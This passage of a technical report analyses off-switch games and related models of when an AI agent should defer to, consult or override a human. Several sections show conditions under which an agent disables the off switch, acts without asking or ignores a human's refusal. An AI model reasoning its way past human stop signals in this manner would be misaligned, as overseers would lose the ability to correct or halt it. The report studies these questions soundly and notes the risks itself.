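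Garber and colleagues also prove a version that applies case by case. If the agent can tell from certain observations exactly what the human has seen, it doesn't need to wait after those observations, even if it should wait after others. For example, the doctor's findings may already be in the file for some patients but not others.

When neither party's observations are redundant, the proposition gives no guarantee to either. This applies to the original agent and the doctor who examines patients, and to Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, where the human knows her operating system and the agent knows the code it is about to run.

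### Why accuracy and agreement are poor guides

A human can have something to add even when a machine is more accurate than she is, as the doctor who examines patients shows. Reversing about 14 percent of the original agent's diagnoses at random would produce a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, just as the doctor is. By Blackwell's theorem, anyone who could have only one of the two opinions should therefore choose the agent's, whatever decision they had to make about the disease. But an agent that also uses the doctor's opinion gets 5 percent more of the diagnoses right.

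Both facts can be true because the theorem compares the signals as if each were used alone. Blackwell showed that, for a question with two possible states, this comparison depends only on the rates of false alarms and missed cases. Redundancy also depends on whether the two parties make the same mistakes. The random reversals leave most of the agent's mistakes in place and add some new ones, whereas the doctor errs independently of the agent and can catch some of its mistakes.

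An opinion that is worthless by itself can even become valuable when combined with another. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of the cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1 percent. If treatment makes sense only above 50 percent, neither opinion would lead to treatment by itself. But treating the patients flagged by both would reach 49 of the 100 sick people in a population of 100,000, along with about 10 healthy ones.

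An AI that mainly summarises an X-ray might be very useful to a novice but add almost nothing for an expert who has already studied the image. Amin and colleagues conclude that an AI's benchmark score can be a misleading guide to how much it will help a particular person. By the same reasoning, a test of how well people do without the AI is a poor measure of what they could add to it.

Most human advice lies between a pure copy of what the agent knows and a fully independent opinion. Amin and colleagues model this as if both parties average clues from a common pool. They measure overlap as the share of the adviser's clues that the listener already has. If the share is 1, the advice is redundant. They also assume that an AI can't reach some clues, such as certain things a doctor notices in the room. An agent could then keep improving by collecting more of the clues it can reach, and could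 overtake the doctor, but her advice would never become redundant.

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) do define redundancy by accuracy in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* They divide tasks into regions, such as school subjects, and call an agent redundant if another agent is equally accurate in every region. This makes sense for their problem, which is to choose one agent for each task. If we treat the easy and hard scans as regions, the best choice is to give the easy ones to the agent and the hard ones to the doctor who examines patients, which gives a V-select of 82.5 percent.

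But the two definitions can disagree. The copying doctor has no information to offer, yet he is not redundant in Bhatt and colleagues' sense, because he is less accurate than the agent in both halves, at 86 and 58 percent. Three readers who each get 60 percent of the hard scans right and make independent mistakes are all redundant in that sense, since any one could replace any other. Yet a majority vote of the three would be right on 64.8 percent of those scans.

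The rate of agreement is no better as a test of whether a person's input is redundant. The copying doctor agrees with the agent 90 percent of the time. A specialist might agree just as often but disagree only when the agent is wrong, and consulting her would raise the agent's performance from 77.5 to 87.5 percent. Frequent disagreement doesn't show that a person's input is useful either, because someone who diagnosed patients by flipping a coin would disagree with the agent half the time and contribute nothing. Identifying redundant input requires knowing which of the disputed answers were correct.

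### Missing information and lack of computing time

All of these results assume an agent that draws every conclusion its evidence supports. A real agent may lack the time or skill to do so. Suppose a radiologist looks at the same scan as the agent and points out a faint shadow that the agent overlooked. If the agent's observation is the whole scan, her remark adds no new evidence, because the scan already shows the shadow, but it is still useful to the agent because it had missed the shadow.

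Whether the radiologist's remark is redundant therefore depends on what counts as the agent's observation. The remark adds nothing to the information in the scan, but it does add to the information in the agent's summary of the scan. Someone who compares only the final diagnoses might find that she adds information and conclude that she has evidence the agent lacks, when the agent actually needs a better way of reading images.

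*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), a paper on what agents that rewrite their own programs can learn to compute, distinguishes a lack of computation from a lack of information. More computation can reveal useful consequences of what an agent has already observed, but it can't recover a fact that the observations leave open. One way to tell which the agent lacks is to give it more time. If human input then no longer improves its performance, the agent only needed to think longer.

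An agent cannot solve some well-defined problems, however much time it has. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Lu points out that this doesn't mean machines will always need people, because nothing in the proof shows that people can solve the problem either.

### A goal that only the human knows

In Lu's own example of necessary human input, a person privately chooses a goal, either 0 or 1, and the agent must output that number. This takes no difficult computation, but everything the agent can observe without her help is the same in both cases. A rule must give the same output for the same observation, so no rule can be right in both cases.

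This follows from a general proposition in Lu's paper. A rule that always gives the correct answer exists exactly when any two situations that look the same to the agent require the same answer. If they require different answers, the agent needs further input to tell them apart. What the agent can observe includes its stored notes and everything that went into building it. Generating more training data from those sources doesn't help, because the new data would also be identical in both situations.

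Suppose a medical agent diagnoses a patient perfectly and knows her prognosis exactly. She can have either surgery, which offers a longer life, or medication, which offers a more comfortable one. If the agent has no other evidence of which she prefers, it still has to ask her.

Lu's proposition is about guaranteed success, and an agent that only has to do well on average might do well enough by guessing. If patients are equally likely to prefer either treatment, and matching the patient's preference has a utility of 1, V-alone is 0.5 and V-consult is 1. If 95 percent of patients prefer surgery, V-alone rises to 0.95. The patient's preference is still private, but not asking now lowers average utility by 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the loss falls entirely on the patients who would have chosen medication.

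In Lu's example, after one truthful message from the human, the agent can output the correct number every time without asking again, as long as the goal stays the same. Garber and colleagues show more generally that if the human can send a different message for each observation she might make, there is an optimal pair of policies in which she tells the agent what she has seen and the agent never waits for her approval. The agent doesn't need to wait because it already knows everything she has observed.

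The agent also doesn't need to ask a human when it can learn the goal some other way. For instance, the patient may have stated her preference in an earlier letter, or her family may know it. Lu stresses that a human is necessary only if the missing information has no other source, and that this depends on how people have organised the work. If a hospital's rules require the patient's own consent, nobody else can supply it, however well they can predict what she would say.

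## When leaving the decision to the human costs nothing

Good's theorem does not guarantee that a deferring agent loses nothing, because Harriet's "no" is final even if Robbie has good reason to think she is mistaken. Whether Robbie loses anything by deferring to her depends on how unsure it is about her preferences and how reliably she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out this trade-off in the off-switch game, which has one robot, one human and one proposed action.

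### The off-switch game

The robot moves first and chooses one of the three options in the table below. Acting at once bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the off switch, while waiting lets her allow the action or switch the robot off. The action has utility U for her, and switching off has utility 0. She knows U but can't simply tell the robot, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

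| Robot's move | If she would allow the action | If she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait for her | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and let E stand for an average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected utility of waiting, and the second is the expected utility of the better of the other two moves. Δ is therefore V-defer minus V-alone, and the agent loses no expected utility by leaving the decision to the human when Δ is zero or more.

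Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

To see why, suppose first that E[U] is positive, so that a robot on its own would act. Waiting changes the outcome only when U is negative, because she then stops the action and gets 0 instead of a loss. The gain is the probability of a bad action times the average size of the loss. If E[U] is negative, a robot on its own would switch itself off, and waiting changes the outcome only when U is positive. The gain is then the probability of a good action times its average value. Both cases fit into one formula:

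Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average U when positive) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when negative)

Neither quantity can be negative. In Russell's hotel example they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8, the gain calculated earlier.

The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the size of the incentive varies a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose belief about U follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When μ is positive and the human is rational,

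Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. If the mean is 1, the results are:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |

Raising the mean to 2, with the standard deviation still at 1, reduces Δ from 0.083 to about 0.008. A robot that is nearly sure its plan is good still has a reason to wait, but even a slight drawback to asking, or a slight doubt about the human's judgment, can outweigh it.

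The paper's Corollary 1 covers the limiting case, in which the robot is certain of the action's value, U. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it expects to get 10 by acting and 10 × π(10) by waiting, so waiting is as good only if the human is sure to approve. If it is certain that the action is worth −10, waiting is as good as switching itself off only if she is sure to refuse. A robot that is certain of U will therefore defer only to a perfectly rational human, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. The corollary depends on what the robot believes, so it also applies to a robot that is certain but wrong.

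### A human who sometimes errs

Nobody is perfectly rational, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a *noisily rational* human, who errs at random but less often when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 1, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27 percent of the time, but an action worth 3 only about 5 percent of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her choices approach coin flips.

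For a Gaussian belief, Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is a *correction*, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would act on its own, so she corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, she corrects it by allowing the action. The product |μ| × Pr(C) would be the robot's expected loss if corrections were independent of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such corrections to lightning that happens to knock the robot out.

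The other term measures how much her decisions depend on U. The slope π′(U) is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and its average is high if she distinguishes well between good and bad actions. The formula multiplies this average by σ² because a more uncertain robot has more to learn from her choice.

The proof uses Stein's lemma for Gaussian distributions, which states that E[U × f(U)] equals μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)] for a smooth function f. Setting f = π shows that waiting is worth μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative changes only the first term. When μ is positive, the alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ, so the first term becomes −μ times the probability that she switches the robot off. When μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the first term remains μ times the probability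 that she allows the action. Both equal −|μ| × Pr(C).

Here is the earlier example again, with a mean of 1 and a human whose β is 1:

| Standard deviation | Gain from her judgment | Loss from corrections if they were random | Δ | Δ with a rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.279 | −0.231 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 0.396 |

The robot should act without waiting in the first two rows and wait in the third. The human is the same in every row, and only the robot's uncertainty changes.

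For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(U) × (1 − π(U))] / β. It is low if β is high, because her choices then depend little on U. It is also low if the robot can predict her choice, since π(U) × (1 − π(U)) is close to zero when she is almost certain to allow the action or almost certain to stop it. If μ is exactly 0, the loss term disappears and waiting is best for any finite β, because acting and stopping have the same expected value and even a slight tendency to choose well makes her decision better than either.

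A human who decides at random never helps. If she approves with probability p regardless of the action's utility U, waiting for her is worth p × E[U]. That is between 0 and E[U], and the robot can get the better of those two without her, by switching off or by acting. If Harriet flipped a coin over the hotel, proposing it would be worth 5, compared with 10 for booking it unasked. Waiting can tie with deciding alone only if the robot is indifferent between acting and switching off, or if her random choice always matches the robot's.

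Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated what happens when a designer makes a robot more uncertain than the evidence supports. The robot received a noisy signal of what a customer wanted, and customers got the most value when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, which raised Δ, but lowered the value it produced because it ignored good evidence about what to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

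### Other models of human error

Bell curves and the formula for π(U) are convenient, but real beliefs and real mistakes may look different. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replaced them with five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. Acting unasked then beats deferring when

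P(good) × P(she refuses, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she refuses, if bad) × average loss

The left side is the value lost when she wrongly refuses, and the right side is the harm prevented when she rightly refuses. Her mistaken approvals don't appear because a robot that acts without asking would have taken the same actions.

The result needs a further condition, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as valid for any pattern of errors. The human's chance of making a mistake must not depend on how good a good action is, or on how bad a bad one is. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and she refuses half of those worth 1 and none of those worth 9. Her refusals lose an average of 0.25 per good action. The five numbers would give a loss of 1.25, because they combine a refusal rate of one quarter with an average gain of 5. A noisily rational human makes most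 of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the test overestimates the loss from her mistakes.

Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as someone who temporarily tries to minimise her own utility. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive and object that the robot in that model never learns anything about what she wants. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of comparisons between options. If the task is to cook a risotto, she might say that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. The robot estimates her utility function from the list, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one, or leave the choice to her. Her comparisons and her final choice both contain random errors, which matter most when two options are almost equally good.

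They prove that the outcome depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality as follows:

| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, in each of which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. They tried four ways of estimating the human's utility. One kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network might, and a robot using it never deferred. The other three kept track of uncertainty and led to broadly similar decisions. The simulations illustrate the proof but aren't independent evidence for it, since a robot without uncertainty has nothing to gain from a human who errs.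 They do show that, even with the same data, whether a robot ever defers can depend on how its designer represents its estimates.

Benavoli and colleagues interpret a robot's decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, although a robot could act without asking and without disabling the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates these two actions. In its version of the game, the human's preferences can include an instruction to shut down, and the robot has explicit moves for blocking or causing its own shutdown.

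### When a "no" may be a mistake

Neth shows how little error it can take to tip the balance. Return to the hotel that is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Harriet. Booking at once is worth 40, and proposing the booking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Now suppose that, with probability ε, Robbie receives the wrong answer. It may have misheard her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. There is a 90 percent chance that she would like the hotel, which would then be worth 45 on average, and a 10 percent chance that she would dislike it, at an average cost of 5. Deferring is therefore worth

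0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. In Russell's original example, where the hotel is worth from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε for deferring and 10 for booking at once. Deferring remains better there until ε reaches about 31 percent.

The limits differ because refusals can bring much less benefit in Neth's example. Correct refusals save Robbie only 0.5 on average, so a small number of mistaken ones, each losing about 45, is enough to cancel the benefit.

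A consulting agent hears the same answers but can overrule them. Suppose ε is 2 percent and Harriet seems to say no. The chance that she would like the hotel drops from 90 percent to about 16 percent, so she probably meant it. But the consulting agent still books the hotel, because she would gain 45 if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, which makes booking worth about 2.8 on average.

| Error rate | V-alone | V-defer | V-consult |
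|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.7 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |

The consulting agent starts ignoring refusals at exactly the error rate where deferring becomes worse than booking unasked. The deferring and autonomous agents act differently only when the human would say "no", since the deferring agent then drops the plan and the autonomous agent goes ahead. Deferring is therefore worse exactly when booking despite a "no" is worthwhile, which is also when the consulting agent would book. Its performance then equals V-alone because the human's answer no longer changes its decision.

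Neth calls it "cold comfort" that such an agent would listen to people before ignoring them. The off-switch game was supposed to show that a robot would let people stop it, but this agent would carry on after being told to stop.

Neth argues that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will refuse to defer, even if people rarely send the wrong signal about whether they want to be booked into a hotel. If the hotel's value lay between −1 and 99, the robot would defer only if people made no more than about one mistake in 10,000. Neth also thinks designers shouldn't build robots to assume that people always send accurate signals, because a robot with such a poor understanding of human psychology would do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

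Strategic lies are less of a worry if the robot shares the human's utility. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an honest message is then always best for her, provided she errs only by failing to tell similar options apart. They add that if her choices contain random errors, a misleading message can sometimes serve her better in a single round. Neither result helps with misheard answers or self-deception.

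A referee raised a different objection, that a robot shouldn't always defer if it has good reason to doubt the human's answer. Neth agrees, provided the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If people can send misleading signals, the robot's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify.

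Wrongly letting a robot act alone can lose much more value than wrongly making it defer. With an error rate of 2 percent, forcing Robbie to defer loses about 0.3 if it is right that the hotel is worth from −10 to 90. Letting it book unasked loses about 7.5 if the true range is −40 to 60. A designer who saw more than a 4 percent chance that the second range was the true one should therefore make Robbie defer. Robbie would agree if it had the same doubt, but a robot with badly chosen beliefs may not have it. Neth borrows a high-stakes example from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident people wouldn't mind might go ahead without asking.

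### Disobeying orders

In the off-switch game, the human can only approve or refuse. Milli and colleagues let the human give the robot a specific order at every step, after which the robot chooses its own action. They call this robot autonomous, but in this report's terms it is a consulting agent, and its autonomy advantage is V-consult minus V-defer.

In the model, each action has a list of features. For a hotel, these might be the price and the distance from the station. The reward from an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight the human gives it. Only she knows the weights. If she is noisily rational, she is more likely to order the robot to take actions with a higher reward, but she sometimes orders a poor one. Three theorems describe what an ideal robot gains by using its own judgment.

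By Theorem 1, the robot's best policy is to use all the orders so far to work out the average of the weights it considers possible, then choose the action with the highest reward under that average. The average is enough because the reward is proportional to the weights. Carrying out the latest order is always one of the robot's options, so it never expects to do worse than an obedient robot in any round.

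According to Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate of the weights eventually converges to the true weights, the autonomy advantage approaches its maximum, which is how much better the best action is than the one the human orders, averaged over many rounds. By then the robot obeys an order only if it is the best one the human could have given.

According to Theorem 3, the ideal robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is, the robot can rule out any weights under which one of her orders was not the best. Her latest order is best under all the weights that remain, so obeying it is also best. V-defer and V-consult are then equal. If she isn't perfectly rational, the robot eventually learns enough about her weights to recognise some of her mistakes.

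Milli and colleagues simulated a human with 10 random weights who chose among 10 actions at each step, with β set to 2. Their robot used the weights that made her past orders most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). It earned more than an obedient robot and obeyed less as it learned. When the human was more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage was larger because she left more room for improvement. But the advantage took longer to appear, since her orders were worse evidence of what she wanted.

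The maximum likelihood estimate isn't ideal in theory, but it has two safety advantages. A robot that uses it follows the human's first order as long as some possible weights would make that order the best one. The robot also makes the same choices if it misjudges β, the parameter for how erratic she is, because changing β multiplies all of the estimated weights by the same number and doesn't change the ranking of actions. The same mistake can change the choices of the ideal robot from Theorem 1, which combines her orders with its initial beliefs and uses β to decide how much the orders count.

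An incomplete list of features causes a more serious problem. Suppose Robbie's model contains only price and distance, and assumes that everyone dislikes both. Harriet tells Robbie to book the more expensive and more distant of two hotels because it is quieter. No weights in Robbie's model can explain her order, so Robbie concludes that she has made a mistake and books the noisy hotel. In the simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that it did worse than if it had simply followed orders.

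This does not contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's model is correct. A consulting agent with a misspecified model still expects to do at least as well as a deferring agent, but its expectation is wrong. Having too many features did much less harm. The robot was somewhat too obedient at first, but it eventually reached the maximum advantage because it could learn that the extra features didn't matter.

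Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had heard no others. With a complete list the answer should nearly always be yes, so if it is often no, the robot stays obedient from then on. In simulations this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. However, the simulated human was still noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not, so passing the test doesn't prove that the robot understands someone.

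### Trusting someone with every decision

The results so far concern particular decisions and kinds of human error. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask more generally what you must believe about someone to let them make any decision for you. They imagine giving power of attorney to an expert who acts on her own probabilities but uses your utilities, so common payoff is part of the setup. You should be willing to do this when V-defer is at least as high as V-alone for every possible decision.

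It can make sense to let an expert decide even if she is unsure that her own opinions are the right ones to follow. The traditional requirement, that you should be ready to adopt the expert's probabilities as soon as you learn them, is therefore too strict. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which seem equally likely to you. If A is true, the expert is 90 percent confident of A. If B is true, she is 80 percent confident of B. She is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should be happy to let her decide. But if you learned that she was 90 percent confident of A, you would be certain of A, not 90 percent confident, because she has that opinion only when A is true.

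Now suppose there are two possible answers, and the expert is always 80 percent confident in the wrong one. If she bet on your behalf, winning 1 for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one, she would lose every time, so you would do better on average by picking at random.

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition called *total trust*, which separates these cases. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

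your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

An estimate here is an expected value. If you learn only that the expert values a house at 300,000 or more, your estimate should be at least 300,000. The condition also implies that if you learn only that her estimate is at most some amount, yours should be at most that amount. You don't have to agree with her exact figure.

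They prove that total trust holds exactly when you would let the expert make every decision. If total trust fails, then for some X and some t, your estimate of X would stay clearly below t even after you learned that the expert's was at least t. If she had to choose between X and a fixed payment just under t, she would choose X whenever her estimate was t or more. In those cases you would expect the fixed payment to be better, so you would not want her to make this choice. Conversely, they show that if you would rather make some decision yourself, total trust fails for some quantity.

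The condition has to cover the expert's estimates of quantities, such as a bet's payoff, as well as her probabilities for claims. In one of their examples, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. A bet pays 29 in the first, and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. Whichever possibility is true, the expert's probabilities favour the bet, so she would always accept it. By your probabilities, leaving the decision to her would lose you 0.26 on average. Yet she would have counted as trustworthy under an earlier principle of Dorst's, which compared only your probabilities with hers.

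Total trust also explains the limit in Neth's example. Suppose we treat Harriet's "no" as an estimate that the booking is worth 0 or less. If 1 percent of her answers are wrong, Robbie's own estimate after a "no" is about −0.8, so it agrees with her. If 2 percent are wrong, its estimate is about 2.8, so it doesn't totally trust her about the booking's value and would rather decide for itself.

Someone who knows everything relevant that you know and reasons correctly from it always satisfies the condition, provided you believe this about her. This is why Garber and colleagues could let the human make all the decisions when the agent's observations were redundant. But an expert can also earn total trust without knowing everything you know, as long as her opinions are a good enough guide to the truth.

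Few people deserve that much trust on every subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. So they also define trust on a single question, which covers only decisions that depend on its answer. An agent could then hand over every decision about Harriet's tastes but keep those about train times.

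You totally trust an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as your own by every reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) notes that these measures score estimates of one quantity at a time, and that trust on all subjects together requires a measure that scores estimates on all of them at once.

Consulting an expert can be better than deferring to her even when you trust her totally, because total trust means only that you expect her decisions to be at least as good as those you would make without hearing from her. You would trust the expert who is 90 percent confident of A when A is true and 80 percent confident of B when B is true with any decision. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the answer is A and loses 19 if it is B. You would decline it on your own, and so would she, since even at 90 percent confidence she would expect to lose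 1, so V-alone and V-defer are both 0. If she told you her probability and left the decision to you, you would know the answer for certain and take the bet whenever the answer was A, so V-consult is 0.5.

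## When the human and the agent each know something the other does not

One party can decide alone if it knows everything useful that the other knows, but a person and an AI agent often each know something the other doesn't. A user knows things about her computer that a coding agent can't see, and the agent has read code that she hasn't. If either decides alone, some useful knowledge goes unused. Performance then depends on how they divide the decisions and how much they can tell each other.

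### The file-deletion game

In the main example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has a script that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. It can run the script, drop it, or ask her for approval, and she can answer only yes or no.

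| | Legacy script | Modern script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes an old system, while legacy code on a new system only fails to delete the files. Dropping the script is worth 0, and the four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

An agent that decides alone knows which column a script is in but not which row. A legacy script is worth 1 on average, so the agent runs it. A modern script is worth 0 on average, so it may as well drop it. V-alone is therefore 0.5.

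If the agent always asks, the human decides knowing the row but not the column. Running a script on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. Running one on version 2.0 is worth 2, so she approves. V-defer is therefore 1.

Without talking, the two do best if the agent runs legacy scripts without asking and asks about modern ones, while she still approves only on version 2.0. The scripts that run are worth 3, −1 and 5, which gives a V-select of 7/4. Someone who knew both the version and the script would also avoid the −1, so V-pooled is 2.

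| Arrangement | Scripts that run | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | Legacy on both versions | 0.5 |
| Agent always asks | Both scripts on 2.0 | 1 |
| Agent asks only about modern scripts | Legacy on both versions, modern on 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Pooled information | Legacy on 1.0, modern on 2.0 | 2 |

The agent shouldn't ask the human about legacy scripts. She knows whether they would work, but she can't see what kind of script she is approving. She refuses on version 1.0 for fear of a crash and approves on version 2.0, and both decisions are wrong for legacy code. Asking her about a legacy script yields −0.5 on average, compared with 1 for running it without asking.

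She could get legacy scripts right by approving only on version 1.0, but then she would get modern ones wrong. Her yes or no is more useful for modern scripts. Knowing the version raises the average value of a modern script from 0 to 2.5, because it prevents a crash. It raises the average value of a legacy script only from 1 to 1.5.

### What the human can infer from being asked

If the human knows the agent's policy, she learns something whenever it asks her. In the file-deletion game, a request for approval means that the script is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication and point out that it can give her one bit of information about what the agent has seen. Harriet made the same kind of inference when she worked out from Robbie's proposal that the hotel was quiet.

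In the file-deletion game, the inference doesn't change the human's decisions, since she would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0 anyway. It does matter in the earlier coin game, where each party sees one coin and acting gains 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. Suppose the agent acts when its coin shows heads and asks when it shows tails. The human infers from the question that the agent's coin shows tails, so she approves only if hers shows heads. They act in three of the four cases, with payoffs of −1, 2 and 2, and earn 0.75 on average.

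If she overlooked the hint, she would think that acting is worth 0.5 on average whatever her own coin shows, so she would always approve. Asking her would then be pointless, and the best payoff would fall to 0.5.

### Better information cannot lower the best joint payoff

Blackwell's theorem compares signals for a single decision-maker. In *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) extended the comparison to several players who want the same outcome but receive different signals. They call one information structure better than another if the highest payoff the players can reach with the first is at least as high as with the second. They give versions of the result for Nash equilibrium and three other solution concepts, which differ in how much the players may communicate.

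Garber and colleagues apply this to the off-switch game. One information structure is at least as good as another in every such game exactly when a *coordinated garbling* of the first produces the second. A coordinated garbling adds noise to each party's observation separately, though a shared random device, such as a coin toss independent of the state, may determine which kinds of noise to add.

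One direction of the proof starts as it does for a single decision-maker. The human and the agent can match the payoff they would get with the worse information by adding the noise themselves. That payoff is an average over the results of the coin toss and the noise, so at least one fixed pair of policies must do as well without any randomness, and the best pair does at least as well as that one.

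The argument requires the human and the agent to have common interests. When interests are opposed, being better informed can leave you worse off, because other players who know about it may change their behaviour. The argument also assumes that the human and the agent find and follow the best pair of policies for whatever information they have.

### Why an agent may ask a better-informed human less often

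Garber and colleagues show that teaching a human more can make an agent defer to her less often, even though it should always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. Another version of the file-deletion game has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely scripts, A and B.

| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

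Suppose first that the human knows only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, a script is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses, but she approves on version 2.0. The agent does best by always asking, which gives a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she knows the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0 but approves on version 1.1, where a script is worth 0.5 on average. Approving on version 1.1 is right for script B but wrong for script A. If the agent has script A, asking her no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1 and still gives up the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The agent therefore runs script A without asking and asks only about script B, for a payoff of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

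| | Human knows the first digit | Human knows the full version |
|---|---|---|
| V-alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| V-defer | 1 | 7/6 |
| V-select | 1 | 4/3 |
| V-pooled | 1 | 5/3 |
| Query rate | 100% | 50% |

All the payoffs that involve the human rise or stay the same, as the theorem implies, but the agent asks half as often. An agent forced to ask every time would also do better than before, at 7/6 instead of 1. But forcing it to ask now lowers the payoff by 1/6, whereas before it made no difference.

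Keeping the agent ignorant can also backfire. In another of their examples, an agent can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. Her code has few, some or many bugs, each with probability one third.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
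| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An agent that can count the bugs should go ahead if there are many, since both kinds of programmer would benefit. Otherwise it should ask the programmer, because novices will approve and experts will refuse. This produces every gain in the table and none of the losses, so the payoff is 11/6.

Suppose the agent can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few. If there are more than a few, trying to fix them is worth 0.5 on average even to an expert, so the agent goes ahead without asking. It now asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the payoff drops to 5/3 because experts with some bugs lose 1.

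A designer who tested this agent without a human would miss the value of its ability to tell "some" bugs from "many". V-alone is 4/3 with or without that ability, because an agent on its own would try to fix the bugs in both cases. The ability is useful only when the agent can ask someone whether she is an expert.

Garber and colleagues explain both examples by listing the sets of situations in which the human and the agent can arrange to act. Better information makes new sets possible, and the best of these may require the agent to ask more often or less often. For instance, once the human knows her full version number, the two can act in every situation except the one where acting loses 5, but only if the agent runs script A without asking.

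Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if the agent asks less, even when the payoff rises. The payoff in a model may leave out part of what a person wants, so an agent that bypasses her to increase it could do harm. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples prove only that better-informed humans, or less-informed agents, don't always produce more deference.

### What changes when they can talk

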